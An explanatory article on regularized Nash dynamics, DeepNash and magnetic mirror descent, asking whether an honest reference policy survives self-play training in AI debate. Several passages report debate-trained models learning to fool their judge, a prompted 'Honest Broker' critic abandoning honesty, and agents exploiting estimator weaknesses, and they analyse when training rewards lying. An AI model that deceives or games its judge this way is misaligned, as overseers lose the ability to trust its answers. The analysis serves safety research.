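# Replacing the reference policy in regularized Nash dynamics, and what becomes of an honest reference

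## Oversight games, Nash play and what a reference policy is for

Regularized Nash dynamics trains an artificial agent to play a competitive game through self-play, meaning against copies of itself. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training penalizes the agent for departing from a second policy, the reference policy, which the method replaces from time to time with the latest solution. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) used the method to build DeepNash, an agent that won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced a closely related method, magnetic mirror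 descent, in which the reference policy is called the magnet.

In Stratego, the first reference policy doesn't matter as long as the agent ends up playing well. In an oversight game, by contrast, a judge determines the payoffs, and the purpose is to make trained models answer honestly. A developer may choose the first reference because it mostly answers honestly, and hope that some of this honesty lasts through training.

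### Zero-sum games and exact play

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. In matching pennies, a standard small example, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point to the second if they differ. A player who always chooses heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, so good play has to be random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as heads 60% of the time and tails 40%.

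A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads half the time. It is an interior equilibrium, because every action has a positive probability. In a pure equilibrium, each player always takes one action. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but a given player's expected payoff is the same in all of them.

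Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard by how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it. If a matcher plays heads 60% of the time, the opponent's best response is to always play tails, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 points per round. If the matcher plays heads 50% of the time, the gain is zero.

The penalties in this subject use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

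KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the actions a.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. For example, the divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads 99% of the time is about 1.61, while the reverse divergence is about 0.64. The first number is larger because the fair coin often lands tails, which the biased coin almost never does. If the biased coin never landed tails, the first divergence would be infinite. For this reason, a reference policy normally has full support, meaning that it gives every action positive probability.

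### Debate as a game

The oversight game discussed here is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The agents can share weights, so that a single model argues against itself. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

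Developers now train large models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which was not trained further. The model plays both generator and critic. The generator writes a solution and receives r, the share of the judge's votes in its favor, while the critic attacks the solution and receives 1 − r. When trained without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one.

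That result depended on a limit on the length of critiques. Without the limit, the critic won nearly every exchange by writing long critiques, which the judge wrongly favored. Kenton and colleagues think debate training, by default, probably teaches debaters to fool the judge. So the payoffs of an oversight game are only as accurate as its judge, and exact play of the game need not be honest.

### Why self-play cycles, and what a penalty changes

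Suppose both players of matching pennies learn by shifting probability toward whichever side has done best so far, and the matcher starts out favoring heads. The opponent does better with tails, so it shifts toward tails. Once the opponent plays mostly tails, the matcher also does better with tails and comes to favor it. Play circles the 50/50 point without settling on it.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that play cycles instead of converging under a family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader. Under these rules, each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes its accumulated payoff minus a smoothing term. In any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, and for almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof relies on two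 facts. Learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. A certain measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant, so the payoff differences remain bounded. The theorem applies to learning in continuous time. For learning in discrete steps, Sokota and colleagues note that plain gradient learning by both players diverges or cycles at any positive step size.

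The regularization in these rules is a smoothing term in the learning rule. Unlike DeepNash's penalty toward a reference policy, it does not change the game's payoffs, and no choice of smoothing term stops the cycling. The cycling is consistent with the older result that the average of play over the whole run approaches an equilibrium. But the average of many neural networks is hard to compute, so for large models the current policy is the one that matters. Convergence of the current policy is called last-iterate convergence.

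Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, obtained it by changing the payoffs. Write π for a player's policy, μ for its reference, π′ and μ′ for those of the opponent, and η for the regularization strength, the weight of the penalty. When the player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player receives

payoff(a, b) − η log( π(a) / μ(a) ) + η log( π′(b) / μ′(b) ).

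On average, the middle term penalizes the player by η times the KL divergence of its policy from its reference. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum. With these payoffs, the previously constant distance shrinks at a rate of at least η times the remaining KL divergence between the equilibrium and current play, summed over the two players. The current policies therefore converge.

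They converge, however, to the regularized equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included in the payoffs. In the DeepNash paper, Perolat and colleagues work through an example in matching pennies where both players have a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. Learning settles with one player on heads 89.6% of the time and the other on heads 26.3% of the time, whereas both would play heads 50% of the time in the original game's equilibrium. A best-responding opponent could win about 0.79 points per round against the first policy and 0.47 against the second. A uniform reference would have done no harm here because the equilibrium is itself uniform, but in most games it isn't. If a match on tails is worth 10 points instead of 1, the original game's equilibrium puts a probability of 11/13 on heads, and a uniform reference shifts both players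 away from it. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning in games with hidden information, describes the same problem in magnetic mirror descent, where a fixed reference with positive regularization strength keeps exploitability above zero however long training runs.

Cycling has been a concern for debate from the start. Irving and colleagues imagined that both agents might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One agent could then go back to lying and win for a while. There is little evidence of cycling so far. Kenton and colleagues matched generators against earlier and later critics from the same training run, which should reveal cycling, and saw no clear sign of it. The generator improved over roughly the first 40% of the run and the critic over roughly the first quarter, with no consistent gains after that. But this was only one task and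 one judge, and training can settle on bad strategies without cycling. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments with prover–estimator games, a variant of debate in which one player argues for a claim and the other assigns probabilities. The agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, regardless of the equilibrium incentives.

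### Two jobs for one reference

For stopping the cycles, almost any fixed reference policy works about as well as another. The convergence argument of Perolat and colleagues holds for any μ with full support, and their procedure starts from a uniform policy, which carries no information about good play. DeepNash also learned without any human games.

A reference can also be chosen for its content, when it has a property that the payoffs do not reward. The clearest example comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that mixes competition with cooperation. An agent that learns Diplomacy purely by self-play develops its own conventions and does badly among humans, who have different ones. As a remedy, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested computing each move by search, with a KL penalty toward an anchor policy that imitates human players. At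 a moderate penalty, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty to self-play training. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, its two agents had the highest average scores among players with more than two games.

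They also tested self-play that started from the human policy but had no penalty. It did better than self-play from scratch, but it still drifted away from the ways of playing that work with humans. The penalty was therefore needed throughout training to keep play close to the human policy.

The comparison with debate has a limit. Human-like play helps an agent score in Diplomacy because the agent needs other players to cooperate. In a two-player zero-sum game there is no one to cooperate with, and an earlier self-play agent reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without human data. Honesty may likewise not improve the score in a debate. The developer wants honesty because the judge can be wrong, which is a reason outside the game.

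When the payoffs and the starting behavior conflict, training tends to move behavior toward what the payoffs reward. Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and its behavior matched that of a critic prompted to attack. The same pressure also had a good effect, as generators prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the usual accuracy. These runs show that starting with honest behavior is weak protection by itself. They don't show what a penalty toward an honest policy would have done, because the critic was only prompted to be honest.

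### One number for the value of a lie

A very small game is enough to show what an honest reference does under a fixed penalty. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed how to reduce a debate to its opening answers. Suppose that both debaters will argue as well as possible afterwards and that chance decides who speaks first. Then each pair of answers has a definite expected payoff, and the choice of answers is itself a symmetric zero-sum game. Let there be two possible answers, an honest one and a lie. Symmetry makes equal choices pay 0, which leaves a single number, d, for what a liar wins from an honest opponent. The payoffs to one debater are:

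| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −d |
| Lie | d | 0 |

An experiment by Irving and colleagues gives an example value for d. Two agents saw a handwritten digit. One committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever false label worked best. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, d was about −0.78 on average. The lie won on the remaining images, so the sign of d can differ from one question to the next, even with the same judge.

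The only Nash equilibrium has both debaters always lying if d is positive and always being honest if d is negative. Designers of debate protocols aim for the negative case, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a successful protocol as one in which every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The equilibrium is pure and unique in both cases, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that plain learning converges to such an equilibrium. Learning therefore doesn't need a reference policy to stabilize it, so any effect the reference has comes from its content.

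Now add a fixed reference that lies with probability m, and let the debater lie with probability p. If the opponent lies with probability q, lying earns (1 − q)d and honesty earns −qd. The difference is d, whatever q may be. The debater therefore chooses p to maximize p · d minus η times the KL divergence from the reference. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

d = η [ log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( m / (1 − m) ) ],

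and, after rearranging,

p / (1 − p) = m / (1 − m) · exp(d/η).

The odds of lying are the reference odds times exp(d/η). Sokota and colleagues give the exponential form of such equilibria for general payoff matrices. For a reference that lies 1% of the time, the formula gives these rates of lying:

| Regularization strength η | d = 0.05 (lying pays) | d = −0.05 (lying costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.95% |
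| 0.2 | 1.28% | 0.78% |
| 0.05 | 2.67% | 0.37% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 0.007% |

With η = 0.2, when lying raises the debater's payoff, exact play would mean lying every time, but the penalty holds lying to 1.28%. Lies would outnumber honest answers only if d exceeded 0.92. When lying lowers the debater's payoff, exact play would mean never lying, but the debater still lies 0.78% of the time because the reference did and the loss is too small to outweigh the penalty. If d is exactly zero, the payoffs favor neither choice and the debater copies the reference, lying 1% of the time.

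Exploitability depends only on the payoffs, not on whether an answer is honest. The policy that lies 1.28% of the time loses about 0.049 per debate to an opponent that always lies, which is nearly the whole value of the lie. The policy that lies 0.78% of the time loses only 0.0004 to an opponent that is always honest. By the standard of exact play, the first policy's honesty, which the reference protects, is an error that training should correct.

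A developer who wants exact play could weaken the penalty. The lower rows of the table show that this removes the leftover lies where lying lowers the player's payoff, but also removes the honesty where lying raises it. Regularized Nash dynamics leaves η unchanged and replaces the reference instead. Can training remove the penalty's bias in this way without losing the honesty that the first reference brought?

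## How regularized Nash dynamics and DeepNash replace the reference

Regularized Nash dynamics removes the penalty's bias by solving the penalized game repeatedly, with a new reference each time. In each round, training runs until play settles at the regularized equilibrium, which becomes the reference for the next round. In matching pennies, three replacements remove almost all the effect of a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time.

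### One round of the method

In the DeepNash paper, Perolat and colleagues divide each round into three steps: transform the rewards, let play settle, and replace the reference. The transformed reward is the penalized payoff from the previous section. For taking action a, the player loses η log( π(a) / μₙ(a) ), where μₙ is its reference in round n, and it gains whatever the opponent loses in the same way. The player's own term therefore penalizes actions it chooses more often than its reference does and rewards actions it chooses less often. If the reference plays heads half the time, the player plays heads 80% of the time, and η is 0.2, the player loses 0.094 points for each heads and gains 0.183 for each tails, an average loss of 0.039 points per play.

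With these rewards in place, both players learn by replicator dynamics. The equation comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the share of a type in a population grows when that type does better than average:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [ Q(a) − Q̄ ].

Here Q(a) is the expected transformed reward of action a against the opponent's current policy, and Q̄ is the average of Q over the player's own policy. If Q(a) is 0.1 above Q̄, the probability of a grows by about 10% of its current value per unit of time.

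Play comes to rest when every action earns the same transformed reward. Write r(a) for the expected original reward of action a against the opponent. At the resting point, r(a) − η log( π(a) / μₙ(a) ) is the same for all actions, and solving for π gives

π(a) = μₙ(a) · exp( r(a)/η ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the general form of the previous section's formula for the odds of lying: the old reference, reweighted in favor of actions that earn more.

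When round n converges to a policy πₙ, that policy becomes the reference for the next round, so μₙ₊₁ = πₙ. The opponent's reference changes in the same way.

If a round ends with the same policies it began with, all the log-ratios are zero and the penalty has no effect. Each player's actions then all earn the same payoff in the original game, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Starting from any other pair of references with full support, the round's solution differs from the references. Repeated replacement can therefore stop changing the policies only at an exact equilibrium, although this argument alone doesn't prove that it reaches one.

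The first reference also needs full support, because the formula multiplies the reference's probabilities by positive numbers to get each solution, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero in every later round. If every equilibrium uses that action, the method can't reach an exact equilibrium. If an honest reference gave lies a probability of exactly zero, the method would never learn to lie, no matter how much lying would increase the reward. A neural network that computes its probabilities in the usual way gives every available action at least a tiny probability, so in practice an honest reference does lie, though very rarely, and replacing the reference can make those lies more likely over later rounds.

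### Why play settles within a round

The penalty stops the cycling because play keeps getting closer to the regularized equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues prove this in their 2020 paper by means of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system reaches its resting point. Let π* and π′* be the two players' policies at the regularized equilibrium. The function is the KL divergence of these policies from current play, added up over the players:

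H = KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π′* ‖ π′).

For a game with a single move, the derivation is short. Under replicator dynamics, log π(a) changes at the rate Q(a) − Q̄. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π) therefore falls at the rate

Σ ( π*(a) − π(a) ) · Q(a), summed over the actions a.

This is what the player would gain by drawing its actions from π* instead of π while the value of each action stayed the same. Now add the corresponding sum for the opponent. At the equilibrium, r(a) equals η log( π*(a) / μₙ(a) ) plus a constant. Using this condition and the fact that the players' original rewards sum to zero, all the original rewards cancel, and so do the references. What remains is

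dH/dt = −η [ KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π′* ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π′*) ].

The bracket contains H plus two nonnegative terms, so H falls at a rate of at least ηH, and after time t it is at most H(0) · exp(−ηt). The resting point must also be unique, because play that started at a second one with full support would stay there, but H would be positive and would have to fall.

The reference affects where play settles, but it enters the bound on speed only through the starting distance H(0). The regularization strength η affects both. H is guaranteed to halve at least once every 3.5 units of time when η is 0.2, but only once every 69 units when η is 0.01. A developer who weakens the penalty to remove the bias therefore loses most of the force that stops the cycling. Replacing the reference lets each round keep a strong penalty and settle quickly, while the bias shrinks over the rounds.

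### An extreme reference in matching pennies

The previous section gave the first solution of the matching-pennies example from Perolat and colleagues, in which η is 0.2 and both references play heads 99.9% of the time. The later solutions follow from the same equations.

Let the matcher play heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q. For the matcher, heads earns 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q, so heads is better by 4q − 2. For the opponent, heads is better by 2 − 4p. If the references play heads with probabilities p₀ and q₀, the solution satisfies

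log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + (4q − 2)/η,

log( q / (1 − q) ) = log( q₀ / (1 − q₀) ) + (2 − 4p)/η.

Solving this pair of equations repeatedly, each time with the previous solution as p₀ and q₀, gives the following references. The last two columns show how much a best-responding opponent could win per round against each policy.

| Reference | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads | Exploitability of matcher | Exploitability of opponent |
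|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 1 replacement | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| After 2 replacements | 47.2% | 38.6% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| After 3 replacements | 47.7% | 50.1% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| After 4 replacements | 49.9% | 50.5% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the first round, the matcher has little reason to leave heads because the opponent's reference also favors heads. The opponent wants to differ from the matcher, so it moves to tails despite the penalty. In the second round, the opponent's reference favors tails, so the matcher's probability of heads drops from 89.6% to 47.2%. After that, both players are close to 50%.

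The reference disappears quickly when η = 0.2 because a single round can shift the log-odds by more than the reference's initial preference. A preference of 99.9% is log-odds of 6.9. The rewards for heads and tails can differ by up to 2 points, and dividing by 0.2 gives a shift of up to 10. When η is 1, the largest possible shift is 2, and the opponent still plays heads 71% of the time after three replacements. A stronger penalty therefore delays the loss of the reference but doesn't prevent it in this game, because the only equilibrium is 50/50 and the limit is the same for every first reference with full support.

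Suppose a developer chose the first reference because heads was valuable for some reason outside the game. A fixed penalty with η = 0.2 would preserve much of that preference in the matcher, which would play heads 89.6% of the time, but none in the opponent. With replacement, neither player retains any of it.

### The convergence theorem and its conditions

The matching-pennies run converges, but it is only one example. The main theorem on replacement, in a 2020 paper by Perolat and colleagues, covers any monotone game whose Nash equilibria are all interior. If the first reference is the uniform policy and each regularized equilibrium becomes the next reference, the resulting sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They conjecture that it also converges when the equilibria are not all interior.

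For any two combinations of strategies, A and B, in a game with a single move, we can add up what each player would gain by moving alone from A to B and what each would gain by moving alone from B to A. The game is monotone if this total is never negative. Two-player zero-sum games are always monotone because the total is exactly zero. Many coordination games are not monotone, such as one in which two drivers must both keep left or both keep right. A driver who switches alone loses in either case, so the total is negative. The debate game discussed here is zero-sum, so it meets the condition.

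The 2020 theorem requires an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability. In the two-answer debate game of the previous section, debaters at the equilibrium either never lie or always lie, so one of the two actions has zero probability. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the honest equilibrium that designers of debate hope for or the dishonest one they fear. Matching pennies satisfies the condition. The proof shows that the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the reference falls each time the reference is replaced. Summed over both players in the run above, this divergence falls from 5.5 to 0.62, then to 0.028 and 0.001.

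The theorem almost certainly doesn't cover Stratego either. A Bomb defeats every attacker except a Miner, so a good player has no reason to attack a known Bomb with its strongest piece, and an equilibrium would normally give that move zero probability. DeepNash relied on the conjecture for such games. Proofs for equilibria that are not interior came later, for magnetic mirror descent and related methods.

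The theorem and DeepNash also differ in games with more than one move. In such a game, the player incurs a penalty at every decision. The opponent's reach probability for a decision is the probability that the opponent makes the earlier choices needed to reach it. The learning rule that Perolat and colleagues analyzed weights what happens at a decision by this probability. If the opponent's choices rarely lead to a decision, the penalty there has little effect, and play there may take very long to settle. The theorem divides the added reward by the opponent's reach probability, which restores the penalty to full strength everywhere.

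DeepNash uses the simpler reward, which isn't divided by the reach probability. In a game with hundreds of moves, the probability of reaching any one position is tiny, so dividing by it would produce very large rewards that vary widely between positions. The simpler form also keeps the transformed game zero-sum. In a game with a single move, such as matching pennies, the opponent has no earlier choices and the two forms are the same. Debate has several turns, so the difference would matter there. Under the simpler form, an honest reference would have the least influence in exchanges that the opponent seldom brings about, such as an unusual line of questioning.

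The theorem assumes that each round reaches its regularized equilibrium exactly before the reference changes, which is infeasible in a large game.

### Training DeepNash

Stratego is far too large to solve exactly. Each player arranges 40 pieces, and a game can last about a thousand turns. There are about 10⁵³⁵ possible games, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go. DeepNash is a neural network that takes the board as input and outputs probabilities for where to place pieces and which to move. It doesn't search through future positions as chess and Go programs do.

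To train DeepNash, Perolat and colleagues replaced the exact learning step with an approximation called neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD. An ordinary policy-gradient method adjusts the network's score for an action by the action's advantage, which is how much better than average it is, multiplied by its current probability. Rare actions therefore recover very slowly. NeuRD leaves out the probability, so a rare action can recover as soon as it becomes better than average. Replicator dynamics has the same property, because the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate that depends only on the action's advantage. This matters for an honest reference because the probability of a rare lie can grow about as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as that of a common one.

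The first reference was a network with no knowledge of Stratego. Training ran for 7.21 million steps with η fixed at 0.2. The schedule set the length of each round in advance, so the reference changed whether or not play had settled. The schedule implies about 160 replacements, or one every 45,000 steps on average.

A sudden change of reference would alter the rewards of every action at once. To avoid this, DeepNash moves gradually from the old reference to the new one during the first part of each round. If w is the weight on the new reference, the penalty for an action is

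η [ w · log( π(a) / μ_new(a) ) + (1 − w) · log( π(a) / μ_old(a) ) ],

with w rising from 0 to 1. Combining the logarithms shows that, up to a constant that is the same for every action, this equals the penalty for departing from a single reference whose probabilities are proportional to μ_new(a)^w · μ_old(a)^(1−w). The transition is a continuous path between the two policies, and at its end the old reference has no direct influence left.

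Every solution reached in training has full support, so the network keeps a small probability of blundering on each move, which can lose a piece over a game of several hundred moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage that suppressed very improbable actions. During matches, further filters removed remaining low-probability moves and corrected some known kinds of error. Part of DeepNash's final strength thus came from outside regularized Nash dynamics.

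Cutting off improbable actions would have a mixed effect on an honest debater, because the rule depends only on how probable an action is. If the debater lies in 1% of cases, the cutoff removes the lies, but it removes honest answers instead if training has already made them rare.

Later experiments suggest that the learning step limits the method in large games more than replacing the reference does. *NashPG* (2025) introduces a competing algorithm that also refines its regularization over several rounds. One of its experiments keeps the transformed rewards and replaced reference of regularized Nash dynamics but swaps NeuRD for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method with well-developed safeguards against unstable updates. The swap substantially improved results in larger games, closing most of the gap to the competing algorithm, though it sometimes worsened them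 in the smallest games, such as Kuhn and Leduc poker.

*NashDreamer*, from 2026, builds on the method by combining self-play with a learned model of the game, so that most training can take place in simulated matches. It uses regularized Nash dynamics rather than magnetic mirror descent partly because the former converges to an exact equilibrium and reportedly needs less tuning for each game. The results also show that the replacement scheme doesn't depend on any particular way of generating the training games.

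### How well DeepNash plays

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online platform where many of the strongest human players compete. This 84% win rate placed it among the top three players in the platform's history. DeepNash also played the best existing Stratego programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship, and won at least 97% of its games against each, often all of them.

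These results show that the method can produce very strong play from a first reference that contains no strategy, but they don't establish how close DeepNash came to an exact equilibrium. In a game where both sides start with equal chances, a player at a Nash equilibrium would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Testing whether DeepNash meets this standard directly would require computing a best response to it, and Stratego is too large for that. Fifty matches also give human opponents little chance to find a systematic weakness. The win rates fit the claim that DeepNash approaches an equilibrium, but a strong policy with undiscovered flaws could have achieved them too.

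Exploitability is easier to estimate in a much smaller game. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested regularized Nash dynamics in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs from old tournaments. Some were deliberately weak, and one always played rock. The trained agent could see only the previous throw. It averaged close to zero points per match against the whole group, and lost by 20 to 40 points per match to its most successful opponent. Purely random play lost by about 9 points to its own most successful opponent, so the agent came close to the equilibrium but did not reach it.

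The best tournament program averaged 288 points per match by detecting and exploiting patterns in its opponents' play. The agent trained by regularized Nash dynamics exploited almost no one, not even the weak programs. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that it is hard to exploit but doesn't exploit others. This follows from its objective, which is to reach an equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy limits how much a player can lose against the strongest possible opponent, but in rock-paper-scissors it also gains nothing on average from a weak one.

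### Bluffing as exact play

DeepNash learned to deceive its opponents. In one game against a human expert, it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an enemy Colonel whose identity it already knew. The Colonel has rank 8, and DeepNash had already lost its only piece of rank 9, so the opponent concluded that the pursuer was the Marshal, which has rank 10 and which only a Spy can defeat by attacking. The opponent brought up its Spy, one of the most important pieces on the board, for an ambush and lost it.

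In another game, DeepNash lost a Major and a Colonel early on but learned where the opponent's strongest pieces were. It was well behind in material, but it estimated its chance of winning at 70% and went on to win. The opponent knew little about DeepNash's remaining pieces. DeepNash also varies its starting arrangement from game to game and chooses at random between moves that seem equally good, which keeps opponents from learning its habits.

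DeepNash learned to bluff because Stratego rewards a player for deceiving the opponent. Its training included no demonstrations of bluffing, and its first reference policy neither favored bluffing nor ruled it out.

A small card game shows how the same thing happens when the first reference is almost honest. Two players each put a chip into the pot. The first player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and keeps it hidden. With a high card, it always bets a second chip. With a low card, it can give up its chip or bluff by betting a second one. After a bet, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a second chip. If the opponent calls, the first player wins with a high card and loses with a low one.

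If the first player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold to every bet, and the first player only breaks even on average. At the Nash equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a third of its low cards, the opponent calls two thirds of all bets, and the first player gains an average of a third of a chip per deal. If the first player bluffed less often, its bets would be more believable, but the opponent would fold more often against its high cards. Equilibrium play therefore includes some deception, even though the opponent knows exactly how often the first player bluffs.

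In this example, regularized Nash dynamics uses η = 0.2 and starts from a reference that bluffs with only 1% of low cards, while the opponent's reference calls half of all bets. The solution to the first penalized game, before any replacement, bluffs 30% of the time. The next two solutions bluff 42% and 35% of the time, and the rate then settles toward a third. Even in the first round, the penalty did little to keep the policy near its honest reference, because the stakes were high relative to η. A successful bluff turns a loss of one chip into a gain of one, and this difference of two chips is ten times η.

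An opponent in Stratego or poker can't inspect a hidden piece or card, and no third party decides whether a bluff is believable. In a debate, the opponent can dispute a false statement and give reasons, so lying may well do a debater more harm than good, depending on how the judge decides. Regularized Nash dynamics treats the judge's decisions as part of the game, like the rules of Stratego, so it will train a debater to lie if the judge can be fooled often enough to make lying the better strategy.

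## Magnetic mirror descent and its successors

Regularized Nash dynamics subtracts its penalty from the rewards, so a player choosing an early move also counts the penalties it expects to incur later. Magnetic mirror descent usually leaves the rewards alone and applies the penalty when it updates the policy at each decision. Its basic form keeps the reference policy, or magnet, fixed during training and converges quickly to a regularized equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues also tried two ways of reaching an equilibrium of the original game, one of which moves the magnet. Both worked in small games but had no convergence proof. Later papers proved convergence for a scheme that solves each penalized game before replacing the magnet.

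### One update and its two pulls

Let πₜ be a player's policy after t updates, μ the magnet, and Q(a) the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. As before, η is the regularization strength. The step size s controls how far one update can move the policy. (Papers on the method usually write α for the strength and η for the step size.) The next policy is the π that maximizes

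Σ π(a) · Q(a) − η KL(π ‖ μ) − (1/s) KL(π ‖ πₜ).

Without the two penalties, the player would jump to whichever action currently earns the most. The penalty for departing from πₜ keeps each step short and disappears once play stops moving, so it affects only the speed of learning. The penalty for departing from the magnet remains, so it affects where play settles.

The maximization has an exact solution:

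πₜ₊₁(a) = [ πₜ(a) · μ(a)^(sη) · exp( s Q(a) ) ]^(1/(1+sη)) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms makes the formula easier to read. With w = 1/(1 + sη),

log πₜ₊₁(a) = w · log πₜ(a) + (1 − w) · [ log μ(a) + Q(a)/η ] + a constant.

The bracket describes the best penalized response to the opponent's current policy. Each update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way toward that response. When s and η are both 0.2, the fraction is 3.8%. If both players moved all the way in one update, they could overshoot and keep reacting to each other without settling.

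### Convergence with a fixed magnet

The theorem that Sokota and colleagues prove limits the step size to prevent such overshooting. It uses the same quantity H as the previous section, the KL divergence of the regularized equilibrium from current play, summed over both players. If s ≤ η/L², then after t updates

H(t) ≤ H(0) · ( 1 / (1 + sη) )^t.

L limits how sharply the payoffs can respond to a change in the policies. In a game with a single move, L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The convergence is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with every update.

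In matching pennies L is 1, so with η = 0.2 the largest permitted step is 0.2, and H halves at least once every 18 updates. With η = 0.01 the largest permitted step is 0.01, and halving H can take about 6,900 updates. Halving η quadruples the number of updates because it both weakens the pull and shortens the permitted step.

The limit is the equilibrium of the regularized game, not the original one. For a uniform magnet, economists call it a quantal response equilibrium and use it to model players who choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. The theorem also holds for non-uniform magnets, so it would apply to an honest one. It doesn't require the original game to have an interior equilibrium, because the regularized equilibrium gives every action positive probability whenever the magnet does.

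In games with more than one move, the proof covers a version that works with probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Sokota and colleagues had no proof for the version that updates each decision separately, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, though it converged in all four small games they tried. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, later proved a weaker result for a related method that learns from ordinary action values. They showed that some policy reached during training, not necessarily the last, comes close to a regularized equilibrium.

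Magnetic mirror descent was also much faster in practice than the method in the 2020 paper by Perolat and colleagues. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, that method's best result was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations. Magnetic mirror descent reached the same level in fewer than 1,000 iterations.

### Two routes to exact play

Sokota and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias that a fixed magnet leaves. One keeps a uniform magnet and shrinks both the regularization strength and the step size in proportion to 1/√t.

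The other keeps the strength at 1 and the step size at 0.1, and lets the magnet trail behind the policy. After each update, the new magnet is

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a)^(1−τ) · πₜ₊₁(a)^τ / Z,

with a trailing rate τ of 0.05. On a logarithmic scale, the magnet moves 5% of the way toward the new policy each time. DeepNash blends its old and new references by the same rule, but it then holds the new reference still for the rest of the round. A trailing magnet never stops to let play settle. The first magnet's direct weight in the mixture falls to 0.6% after 100 updates, although the policies that replace it have themselves felt its pull.

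The test games were three-card Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and Abrupt Dark Hex on a 2×2 board, in which players can't see each other's stones. The baseline was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the usual method for solving small games with hidden information. At each decision, CFR tracks how much more each action would have earned and shifts toward the actions that would have earned more. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

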